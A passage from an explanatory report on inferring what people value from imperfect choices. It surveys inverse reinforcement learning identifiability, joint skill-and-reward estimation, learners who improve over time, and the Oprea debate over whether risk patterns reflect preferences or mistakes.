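| To roll exactly this way | She does whatever scores best at that moment |

Every reward function fits the observed behavior π, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π can be paired with any of them. The most troubling pair negates both the goal and the planner, and the two negations cancel, so it predicts the same behavior. Watching the bowler practice doesn't rule this pair out. If she starts hitting strikes, an observer who thinks she wants to miss can say that she is getting even worse at missing.

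Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits the behavior can generate it, so describing the pair takes at least roughly as much code as describing the behavior. The last two pairs in the table consist of a description of the behavior plus a line or two, so they are about as short as a pair can be. A realistic account of what the bowler wants and of all the ways she falls short will be longer, and reversing that account adds only the two minus signs. Choosing the simplest pair therefore favors the empty explanations and barely separates the realistic explanation from its opposite.

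The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is therefore limited to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But the freedom to choose a language doesn't help the observer much, because they would have to know the true pair before choosing a language that favors it.

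Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do, so an observer doesn't need to know the scale. Some pairs of goals lead a perfect planner to the same behavior in one environment and different behavior in another, so observing the planner in more environments can distinguish them. But more environments may not help when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

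Yet everyone at the bowling alley agrees about what the beginner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that people share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or planning that observation alone cannot supply. On this reading, people can know what others want, but only by combining what they see with such assumptions. In bowling, they rely on knowing what the game is for. They have less knowledge of this kind when a newcomer picks a flat or a pension, because sensible people want different things from those.

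### Assumptions that restore an answer

Most IRL programs assume that people follow the noisy-choice formula, with better actions always more likely than worse ones. This rules out the bowler who works against her own goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by Skalse and Abate that, with enough data, this assumption leads to the right conclusion about what is best for the person, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. Many kinds of clumsiness meet this condition, but a habit that leads to the worse option most of the time does not.

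According to Rawat and Rust, economists prefer to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real probabilities. A researcher can then measure the probabilities and treat the beliefs as known. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and newcomers are most likely to violate it. Some economists instead fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, such as by treating inaction as worth zero. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly while getting the other rewards wrong.

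Even a perfect fit to people's behavior is weak evidence of what they value. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always score each action by the logarithm of how often people take it. These scores reproduce the behavior exactly but don't distinguish what people enjoy from what they do as a means to something else, so predictions based on them can fail if the environment changes.

Experiments offer another approach. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work differently enough. But the proof assumes that the agent plans in the same known way in both, and someone who has lived in one for years and arrived in the other last week probably doesn't.

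### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a person values B more than A by 1, but a rule carried over from elsewhere makes her pick A in 8 of 10 choices. An observer who has never heard of the rule assumes independent noise at β = 0.5 and starts out undecided. As with the diner's orders, the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.5) for each choice by which A leads. After ten choices A leads by six, so the odds that she values A more are

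exp(0.5 × 6) = exp(3) ≈ 20 to 1

and the observer is 95% sure that she values A. After twenty choices in the same proportion, the odds are about 400 to 1.

Random errors would seldom mislead the observer this badly. Someone who values B and does choose with β = 0.5 has less than a 1% chance of picking A at least eight times out of ten, and over a longer run of choices they pick B more often than A.

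Estimating her skill from the same ten choices makes the observer's inference worse, because a consistent error looks the same as skilled pursuit of another goal. An 80% share for A fits best if she values A more by 1 and has a β of about 1.4, so she now appears fairly skilled, and the odds that she values A more rise to about 4,000 to 1.

It helps if the observer considers that she may be following a rule. Suppose the observer starts with a 20% chance that she follows a rule that picks A 80% of the time, whatever she values. The observer is 73% sure that she values A after ten choices, 66% after twenty, and 52% after fifty. This confidence falls because each further set of choices makes the rule more likely, and choices made by the rule carry no information about her values. The observer ends up rightly unsure, though without learning that she values B.

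The observer who assumed only noise went from giving the true answer a 50% probability to giving it 5%, and so would have done better not to watch. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also found that a program that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the person's behavior and kept its initial guess.

### Estimating skill along with the goal

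The human operators that robots learn from are often beginners. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, built a method that infers an operator's goal and skill together. They define skill as how well people's actions serve their own objectives, which is close to what competence means in this report.

In the task, a person steers a robot across a floor plan toward a target. The person's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as keeping the path short, staying out of restricted areas and using preferred roads. The program lists many combinations of weights and skill and gives each a probability. After every move, it multiplies each combination's probability by how likely a person with those weights and that skill would be to make that move. For instance, a person who weaves along a preferred road is unlikely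 to be an expert who only wants the shortest path.

The program also needs a way to tell poor skill from indifference. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues make everyone's weights add up to 1, so nobody in their model can care only a little about everything. The model therefore treats erratic driving as a sign of low skill. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It seems reasonable for someone who has agreed to steer a robot, but less so for someone choosing among retirement funds out of duty.

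The method did well with simulated drivers. When the program wrongly assumed a fixed skill level, the behavior based on its inferred weights had a shortfall about a hundred times as large as when it also estimated skill. It could usually tell high, medium and low skill apart after five drives, but needed about 15 to get the weights right. The shortfall was about six times as large when the true combination was missing from the program's list.

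Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then used data from an earlier study in which eight people drew up traffic rules for a robot in a simulated warehouse and drove it to a target themselves. Six of the recorded drives were usable. The table converts the skill estimates to choice precision, so higher numbers mean more skill, and only their order matters. For the last column, the researchers simulated a near-perfect driver with each person's inferred weights.

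| Driver | Inferred precision | Weights: short path / avoiding restricted areas / roads | Wrong-way moves, person | Wrong-way moves, simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 3.6 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 02 | 3.3 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 15 | 3 |
| 06 | 3.3 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 23 | 37 |
| 07 | 1.1 | 0.67 / 0.06 / 0.27 | 15 | 1 |
| 05 | 1.0 | 0.66 / 0 / 0.34 | 36 | 3 |
| 08 | 1.0 | 0.67 / 0 / 0.33 | 40 | 0 |

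Driver 08 took 176 steps and made 40 wrong-way moves. A program that assumed expertise might have inferred that the driver didn't care about the road rules. The joint method instead inferred that the driver was clumsy but cared about short paths and roads. A simulated expert with the inferred weights reached the target in 110 steps and broke no rules.

Driver 07's goals are harder to infer because the program found two explanations for the same drive. Either the driver was skilled and didn't care about roads, or the driver was unskilled and didn't care about restricted areas. One drive was not enough to tell which was right. Driver 01 spent 86 of 148 steps on the preferred roads, yet the program gave roads no weight, and the simulated expert with those weights never used the roads. Drivers 07 and 08 never entered a restricted area, but the program gave avoiding those areas almost no weight.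 Perhaps the areas were out of their way. Still, all these people had drawn up the rules themselves, which is some reason to think they cared about them.

Nobody knew what the six drivers really wanted, so the inferred weights can be checked for plausibility but not for correctness. The method also inherits the weakness of the noisy-choice formula. The simulated drivers all made random errors, but the program would misread a driver with a consistent bad habit, just as the observer misread the person who kept picking A.

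### Errors an observer can undo

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues assume that the driver and the robot agree on how the controls work. Beginners often misunderstand the controls, and Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer these misunderstandings in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues first watch people in tasks with a known goal and use this behavior to work out what people believe their actions will do.

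Say a driver thinks each tap on a joystick turns the robot by 30 degrees, when it actually turns it by 45. When an observer asks her to turn it by 90 degrees, she taps three times, which reveals her belief. Later, with a goal of her own, she taps twice and the robot turns by 90 degrees. An observer who assumed she knew the controls would think she wanted 90, but one who knows her belief can tell that she wanted 60. Similarly, people assume that the American pedestrian in Cardiff wants to live, so they conclude that he is wrong about the traffic.

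Economists can infer people's beliefs from their choices when they study a game with a clear goal. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. By assuming this goal, the researchers could infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning.

Chan and colleagues asked whether irrational people's goals might be easier to infer than rational people's, if the observer knows how they go wrong. They tested this on simulated people, because checking an inference about a real person requires already knowing what that person wants, which is the original problem. In 20 small random environments, they gave simulated people one of 64 possible reward functions and one of eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or plain noise. The program inferring the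 rewards was given the kind of irrationality. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one strength of the irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

They illustrate this with a driver who has to merge. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, so her behavior doesn't show which is true. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays put if she doesn't. Noise can help in the same way. A perfect chooser always picks A, whether it is better than B by 0.1 or by 10. A chooser with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10, so how often she errs shows how strongly she prefers A.

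Chan and colleagues also found that a program could benefit from knowing the type of irrationality even without knowing its exact strength. But a newcomer may be irrational in several ways at once, and the observer seldom knows which.

Researchers have more recently tried to learn the errors from data without describing them explicitly. Schwarzer and colleagues train a program on many examples of behavior paired with the reward it was meant to earn, so that the program learns to infer the reward directly from the behavior. In one test, a simulated robot arm kept reaching for a place offset from its real goal, sometimes as far away as the goal's mirror image. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that works against its own goal. After training, the program could recover the real goal, because the mirrored position still identified it. Consistent errors did less harm than heavy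 noise. So an observer who knows about consistent errors can sometimes infer goals better from them than from noisy behavior, although they mislead an unaware observer more than noise does.

The program could even learn from gestures. When the arm reached toward the place where an object should go without picking anything up, a robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

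These results required 1,280 training tasks with known rewards. With 80 tasks, performance on a pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations fell from 78% to 50%. To get such training data for people, a researcher would have to assign them goals, as in laboratory experiments, and hope that they make the same mistakes when they pursue their own. The guarantee also holds only while the kind of behavior stays the same. A program trained on people's first week at a task could infer the wrong goals from their behavior in the tenth, after they have stopped making their early mistakes.

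### Many imperfect people

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a bound ε on each person's errors, rather than a full account of them. The bound is the most that the person's behavior could fall short of the best possible. They then keep every reward function under which nobody exceeds their bound.

The person who values B over A by 1 but picks A in 8 of 10 choices loses 0.8 per choice on average. If she valued A over B by 1, she would lose only 0.2. An observer who sets the bound ε at 0.8 or more keeps both possibilities. One who sets it at 0.5 overestimates her skill and wrongly concludes that she prefers A. More choices in the same proportion would not correct this error, so it is safer to set the bound too loose than too tight.

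Loose bounds leave many possible rewards, but observing more people can narrow them down. Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and that the set can shrink toward the true reward even if nobody is close to optimal, as long as the group collectively covers enough of the task. By contrast, methods that look for the single best-fitting reward tend to give high scores to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes.

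In simulations on a grid with 20 portals, each simulated person knew the right move at only one portal. The error is how far the best behavior fell short when judged by the inferred reward, with 0 as a perfect result. As the group grew from one person to twenty, the new method's error dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a standard method that assumes noisy choice went from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a small language model, five simulated people each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The new method's inferred reward ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one person and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

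The method needs bounds as input, and Kim and colleagues say these may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That works for arithmetic, which has right answers to check against. The method also assumes that everyone shares one goal, so that one person's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. This may well be true of people learning the same software. But newcomers looking for a flat want different things, so combining their choices would mix up differences in skill with differences in taste.

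### People who are still learning

Most of this research treats a person's way of choosing as fixed, but newcomers get better at choosing while the observer watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can learn from a person who is still learning. Their example is a film recommender whose user tries various genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. The recommender can observe her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

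They use two models of learning. The first relies on regret, which is the total reward a person would have earned by always taking the best option, minus what she earned. A learner is "no-regret" if her average regret per choice shrinks toward zero. Suppose her total regret after T choices is at most √T. After 100 choices she has lost at most 10, or 0.1 per choice, and after 10,000 choices at most 100, or 0.01 per choice.

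An observer can easily learn the best option from a person whose average loss approaches zero over time. Each time, the observer guesses that her last choice was the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from these guesses is at most hers plus 1, so the observer's average loss also approaches zero. If she faces several kinds of situation, the observer remembers her last choice in each, and the extra 1 becomes the number of kinds. This only guarantees good guesses in the long run, because an observer who copies her will also guess badly while she is still choosing badly.

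This observer cannot learn how much better the best option is than the others. A viewer who always picks thrillers might value thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, or both at 0.5. In either case she has no regret and makes the same choices. Any values the observer infers will therefore be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of the two cases, and observing more choices will not reduce the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem for no-regret learners in general. In practice, the size of a preference often matters more than its direction. A recommender system that has only her ranking cannot predict whether she would give up a thriller to watch a comedy with a friend.

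Their second learner never stops making random errors. She follows the noisy-choice formula, but applies it to her current estimate of what each option is worth. Her estimates approach the true values over time. Her errors now carry the missing information, as they did in Chan and colleagues' simulations. The observer counts how often she picks each option and solves the formula for the difference in value:

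d = (1/β) × ln(share of A / share of B)

Suppose β = 1 and A is worth 1 more than B, so that once she knows this she picks A 73% of the time. For her first 50 choices, she wrongly believes that B is worth 1 more and picks A only 27% of the time. After 100 choices, her overall share for A is about 50%, and the observer estimates no difference in value. The estimate rises to about 0.78 after 500 choices and 0.98 after 5,000, because the early mistakes become a smaller share of the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works in general.

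The calculation requires the observer to know β. An observer who assumes β is 2 when it is really 1 will rank the options correctly but estimate every difference in value between them at half its true size. The result therefore leaves the original problem partly open, since the observer doesn't know a newcomer's β.

| What the observer tries to learn | No-regret learner | Noisy learner who converges |
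|---|---|---|
| The best option | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The full pattern of noisy choices that her values imply | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| How much each option is worth | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

For the noisy learner, it is only conjectured that an observer can identify the best option, although it is proved that the observer can infer its exact value. In the simplest case, with one repeated choice, good estimates of the values identify an option that is at least close to the best. But the proved bound holds only after she has tried every option, and it gets weaker the more rarely she picks her least favorite. If true, the conjectures would remove both restrictions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have shown that an observer who can recover the full pattern of choices can also identify the best option, so proving the conjecture about the full pattern would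 prove both.

### Situations that seldom come up

When a person moves between several situations, the guarantee for the noisy learner is much stronger for the situations she is in most often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues weight the observer's error in each situation by the square root of the share of time the person has spent there. If a commuter has driven on dry roads for 396 of her last 400 trips and on ice for four, a mistake about what she wants on dry roads counts almost in full. The same mistake about ice counts about a tenth as much, because its weight is √(4/400) = 0.1. If she has never driven on ice, mistakes about what she wants there don't count at all.

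Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this fair, because nobody can expect good estimates from four observations. But an observer can then satisfy the theorem and still be badly wrong about rare situations. The data are worst there for two reasons. First, the observer has seen only four choices. If the driver makes a given choice 73% of the time, its share in a sample of four will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 2 in a sample of 396. Second, the driver has had only four chances to learn what works on ice, so even a perfect record of her choices would reflect her own poor estimates.

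An observer may not be able to fill the gap with what she does on dry roads. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that this kind of inference can fail even for an AI agent that makes no mistakes. Their assumptions help the observer: the agent always does what it expects to be best, it knows exactly what each action leads to in its familiar environment, and the observer can see how every outcome scores.

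In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments whose effects are related to blood pressure. It then has to choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit everything observed so far but give different results for the new patients. On one account, the average score is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. On the other, it is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An observer cannot tell which account the system has learned, and so cannot predict its choice. If blood pressure at that level was already common among the earlier patients, the observer can sometimes rule a treatment out.

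The same gap can mislead an observer who infers goals from choices. If the system gives the new patients the first treatment, an observer who holds the first account will think that the system no longer aims to help them. But the system may have the same goal as before and have learned the second account.

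## Experiments on risky choice: preference or misunderstanding

Experiments on risk rarely have a known right answer, which makes it harder to tell a mistake from a preference. A person who turns down a gamble may dislike risk or may have misread the offer, and economists have often treated such refusals as preferences. Some economists have recently removed the risk from the same choices, so that there is a right answer, to see how much of the behavior remains.

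### Patterns that look like tastes

The usual benchmark for a gamble is its expected value, the average it would pay over many plays. A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50. Economists call people risk averse if they value a gamble at less than its expected value, and risk seeking if they value it at more.

Most people seem to be both risk-seeking and risk-averse, in a regular way that psychologists call the fourfold pattern. They value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than $2.50, but a 90% chance at less than $22.50. With losses the pattern reverses, and people would pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90% chance.

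Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so someone might refuse a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10. The common ratio effect is a switch in preference when the chances of two prizes shrink by the same factor. Suppose a woman prefers $23 for sure to an 80% chance of $30. If an experimenter divides both chances by five, the choice is between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30, and many people now choose the $30 gamble. This switch violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which the value u of each prize is multiplied by its probability. If we set the value of winning nothing at zero, her first choice implies u(23) > 0.8 × u(30). Multiplying both sides by 0.2 gives 0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30), so she should choose the 20% chance of $23.

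Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes these patterns with two main ideas. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller, and they react more strongly to losses than to gains. The theory fits a great deal of behavior, but that doesn't show whether the patterns reflect people's values. A pension adviser should respect a client's dread of small losses if it reflects the client's values, but should explain the gamble again if the dread comes from misjudging it.

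### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. Participants valued this set as a lottery, in which the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. They also valued it as a "mirror", in which the experimenter would pay the total from all 100 boxes divided by 100. The mirror pays $250/100 = $2.50 for certain, so it is worth $2.50 whatever a participant's attitude to risk.

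Participants valued each set of boxes by going down a list. Each row offered a choice between the boxes and a sure amount, which rose by $1 from row to row. The row where a participant switched to the sure amount gave the valuation. In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online did this for 12 sets of boxes in both versions. By design, the two versions looked almost identical on the screen and differed only in the payout rule.

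Average valuations were nearly the same in the lotteries and the mirrors. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Tastes for risk should produce the patterns in the lotteries but not in the mirrors, and only 14% of participants behaved that way.

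Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made the sums much easier but hardly changed the results. Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough guess. When he ran the experiment on undergraduates with five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern shrank in both versions, but more in the mirrors, where it fell to 82% of its strength in the lotteries. Loss aversion in the mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in the lotteries.

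Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, that the patterns reveal little about tastes for risk, and that policymakers should not accommodate such mistakes. People may still have such tastes, in his view, but their valuations of lotteries do not reliably reveal them.

### How careless answers imitate a taste

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data in 2025 and argued that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn summarized their critique on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery pays and four about how a mirror pays, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

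The critics found other signs of confusion. About 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in the earlier studies the critics checked. Even participants who made no errors on the questions gave incoherent valuations 12.4% of the time, a higher rate than in any of those studies.

Some people may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. But according to Data Colada, people who had no idea what they were valuing could also produce the fourfold pattern, because careless answers tend toward the middle of the scale. On a scale from $0 to $25, for example, random picks would average $12.50, whatever is in the boxes. That is $10 too high for the set worth $2.50 and $10 too low for the set worth $22.50.

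It doesn't take many such people to shift an average. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly and the fifth answers at random. The average for the 10% mirror is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, and the other cases work the same way:

| Mirror | Correct value | Average of random answers | Average for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a $25 gain | $2.50 | $12.50 | $4.50 |
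| 90% of a $25 gain | $22.50 | $12.50 | $20.50 |
| 10% of a $25 loss | −$2.50 | −$12.50 | −$4.50 |
| 90% of a $25 loss | −$22.50 | −$12.50 | −$20.50 |

This group shows all four parts of the fourfold pattern, although nobody in it is risk-averse or risk-seeking. Each careless answer is random, but the errors are systematic on average because the scale has limits. Recruiting more participants would only make the pattern look more certain. Carelessness could also explain why the two versions were correlated, since people who don't pay attention to the lotteries probably don't pay attention to the mirrors either.

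An experimenter can avoid this drift by offering a plain choice between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers push the split toward 50:50, so they cannot create a preference for either side. Wu ran such an experiment and found that people took risks more often for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but he found no such difference with mirrors. But Oprea cites an experiment by the economist Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices over mirrors and lotteries, so changing the format has not settled the question.

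### Means, medians and the whole distribution

Oprea (2025) points out in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that his critics made two changes at once. They dropped everyone who had made an error on the questions and switched from the mean to the median. If one drops the same people but keeps the mean, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion still appear in the mirrors.

Both sides can be right about the same data. In the invented group above, the median valuation of the 10% mirror is exactly $2.50, because most people get it right, but the mean is $4.50. Because the median and mean can differ like this, Oprea plotted every deviation from expected value. About three-quarters of the deviations ran in the direction prospect theory predicts, for both lotteries and mirrors, whether or not the people who had made errors were included. The main difference was that more people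 gave exactly the expected value for mirrors than for lotteries.

Oprea also called the median a "knife's edge" statistic that a few different answers could have moved. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that this was true of the median across all tasks combined, which the critics had not used. For most of the individual mirrors, the median was the same in all 150 random resamples of the data. The mean described few participants; for the 10% mirror, only about 3% of the error-free participants gave a value near it. Simonsohn now thinks the share of people who show an effect is more informative than either statistic.

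The median suggests that a typical person who understood the task gave weight to risk. The mean valuation may not reflect an average person's taste, because a minority who answer carelessly can produce it.

The two sides also disagree about what errors on the questions mean. Oprea designed the questions to teach, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before they could go on. The error rate on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from first to last, and only 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. People who made more errors showed stronger patterns even in the lotteries, where there was no mirror to mistake for a lottery. Oprea takes this as a sign that the errors mostly reflect low effort. He adds that drifting to the middle of the scale is one of the shortcuts he set out to study.

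Both sides accept that careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern. They disagree about how far this applies to earlier studies, which often used simpler questions. In Oprea's data, 21% of answers were incoherent, compared with 3% in the earlier studies his critics examined. This suggests that participants in the earlier studies were less careless, though Oprea objects that his critics compared his data with only a small selection of those studies.

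### An objection from the theory's own history

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the patterns can appear without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine the patterns to risk, since they based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, where changes also matter more than absolute levels. If the same habits of perception shape valuations of mirrors, that supports the theory.

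Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare, while economists usually mean a preference revealed by choice. It was already known that the patterns are not preferences in Oprea's sense, but they are preferences in the usual sense, because people do choose this way. A preference can still be about risk even though it shares a feature with riskless choices, just as people are still human even though they share most of their genes with apes.

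The objection preserves prospect theory as a description of behavior, but it gives no reason to treat the behavior as evidence of values. Wakker himself thinks the patterns are irrational. He cites earlier work in which he and two colleagues used prospect theory to correct for them and estimate people's underlying tastes. This resembles inferring a driver's goal after learning what she wrongly believes about the joystick. The method works only to the extent that the observer has described the error correctly, and it can't recover tastes from random answers.

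### Three ways to look for mistakes

Bernheim and colleagues tested three methods for distinguishing choices that reflect values from those that reflect confusion, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information as the chooser, fully knew the chooser's objectives and could calculate perfectly would have chosen differently.

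In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of colored tickets. One bag might pay $23 for certain, while the other paid $30 on 80% of its tickets and nothing on the rest. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half of the tasks and $1 below in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure amount half the time. Other tasks divided both bags' chances of a prize by five, to test for the common ratio effect. In riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

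The first method checks understanding. Before each choice, some participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each color and what it would pay. A wrong entry suggests that the person has misread the situation. The second method asks people how confident they are in each choice, from 0 to 100, and treats low confidence as a sign of a mistake. The third method, which Oprea's mirrors also use, looks for the same pattern in a riskless task. If the pattern appears there, where it is plainly an error, the observer concludes that it is an error in the risky task too.

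| Method | Choices compared | Took the safe option | Common ratio effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | Table correct | 75% | 15 |
| | Table wrong | 67% | 8 |
| Asking for confidence | Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 |
| | Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Matching with a riskless task | Risky task | 76% | 17 |
| | Riskless task | 64% | 14 |

The common ratio effect is measured here as the drop in safe choices when the chances shrink. In the riskless tasks, the "safe" choice is the bag that corresponds to the safe bag in the risky task.

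The three methods lead to different conclusions about the same behavior. People who understood the bags avoided risk more than people who didn't, so checking understanding gives no reason to think that avoiding risk was a mistake. The confidence ratings imply that the people who took the gamble were mistaken, while the results of the riskless task imply that the people who avoided it were. An adviser would therefore push clients toward safe investments if she trusted the confidence ratings, and toward risky ones if she trusted the riskless task.

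### Why low confidence is a poor warning

A person can be certain that a gamble is the right choice for her and still be unsure of winning. To find out which kind of doubt people meant, Bernheim and colleagues repeated the tasks with 600 new participants and asked them to explain their lowest confidence ratings. The researchers described eight possible reasons, each with an example about a man called Chris choosing between two social events. Participants then rated how much each reason applied to their own choices.

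Four of the eight reasons amount to suspecting a mistake, such as misunderstanding the options or using a shortcut that might be wrong. For risky choices, one of these was the top reason only 22% of the time, while one of the other four was the top reason 87% of the time. These shares add up to more than 100% because of ties. The most common reason by far, at 50%, was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Others were that the two options seemed about equally good, that there was more than one reasonable way to think about them, and that the person didn't know how an outcome would feel.

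In the riskless tasks, a suspected mistake ranked first 52% of the time. The same slider therefore measured different things in different tasks. Asking people instead how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and the available information, raised the share for risky choices to only 38%.

People reported these doubts themselves, and they may have misunderstood the reasons just as others misunderstood the slider. But 83% correctly classified at least three of four practice examples. People also cited the riskiness of their choice about twice as often after taking a gamble as after taking the sure amount, as expected if they understood that reason.

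### Riskless tasks that people take for risky ones

The matching method has a different weakness. The riskless task has to resemble the risky one closely, so people may not notice that the risk is gone. They would then apply their ordinary taste for safety where it makes no sense, and the observer would wrongly conclude that their caution in the risky task was also a mistake.

Bernheim and colleagues could tell from the tables of tickets when this happened. In 12% of the riskless tasks, participants filled in a table that described a gamble. There they took the "safe" bag 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the remaining riskless tasks they took it 53% of the time, with an effect of 4 points. Participants made the opposite mistake, taking a gamble for a sure thing, in only 1% of the risky tasks.

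Another test added a red box on the screen reminding participants that the task involved no risk. They chose the "safe" option in 56% of the riskless tasks, compared with 64% in the main experiment without a reminder or a table to fill in first. In the risky tasks, they still chose the safe option 77% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test with a display like Oprea's, in which the risky and riskless versions looked the same. With a reminder, the two patterns almost disappeared from the riskless tasks. People still picked the smaller amount in 27% of these tasks, but their errors no longer tended toward the "safe" option.

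This experiment also bears on Oprea's argument that errors on the training questions mostly measure low effort. In the risky tasks, people who answered every training question correctly took the safe option slightly more often than the others, 81% against 75%. In the riskless tasks they took it 49% of the time, about what correct answers would give. If the patterns came from lazy shortcuts, these people should have shown them less in the risky tasks too. The main experiment gives another reason to doubt the training, because people who made errors on its practice questions were more likely to misread the riskless tasks later, even after being corrected.

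These results suggest that much of the risk aversion is a real preference, but they don't directly test the fourfold pattern on Oprea's price lists. Bernheim and colleagues asked people to choose between two options. Careless answers in that format move the share of safe choices toward 50%, so they can't explain a share of 75%. On a price list, careless answers move average prices toward the middle of the list, which can look like the fourfold pattern. The risk aversion in the two-option choices is therefore better evidence of people's preferences than the exact size of the fourfold pattern in average prices.

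Even the risk aversion might partly reflect mistakes that none of the methods caught. The comprehension checks missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks. In these cases, people correctly filled in both tables with sure amounts and then picked the smaller one. The researchers suspect that some of them didn't trust their own arithmetic. Risky tasks leave more room for such errors because they require people to understand more than which of two numbers is larger.

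Another experiment, with 375 people, supports the suspicion about arithmetic. Participants chose between two bags that each paid a sure amount, and the researchers varied which amount they had to calculate. When the second bag paid more, 93% chose it if only the first bag's amount required a calculation, compared with 84% if only the second's did. The effect was weak or absent when the first bag paid more. In three large experiments on updating beliefs, judging images and evaluating multi-stage gambles, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues similarly report that most people undervalued options they found complex. A newcomer who avoids options that are hard to work out will keep choosing simpler ones, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preference.

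### Asking people to judge their own choices

Researchers can show people a conflict in their own choices and let them decide what to do about it, rather than diagnosing mistakes from outside. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Another, called independence, forbids the common ratio effect. Accepting a rule meant that it would determine a later choice with real money at stake, so agreeing just to be polite could cost participants money.

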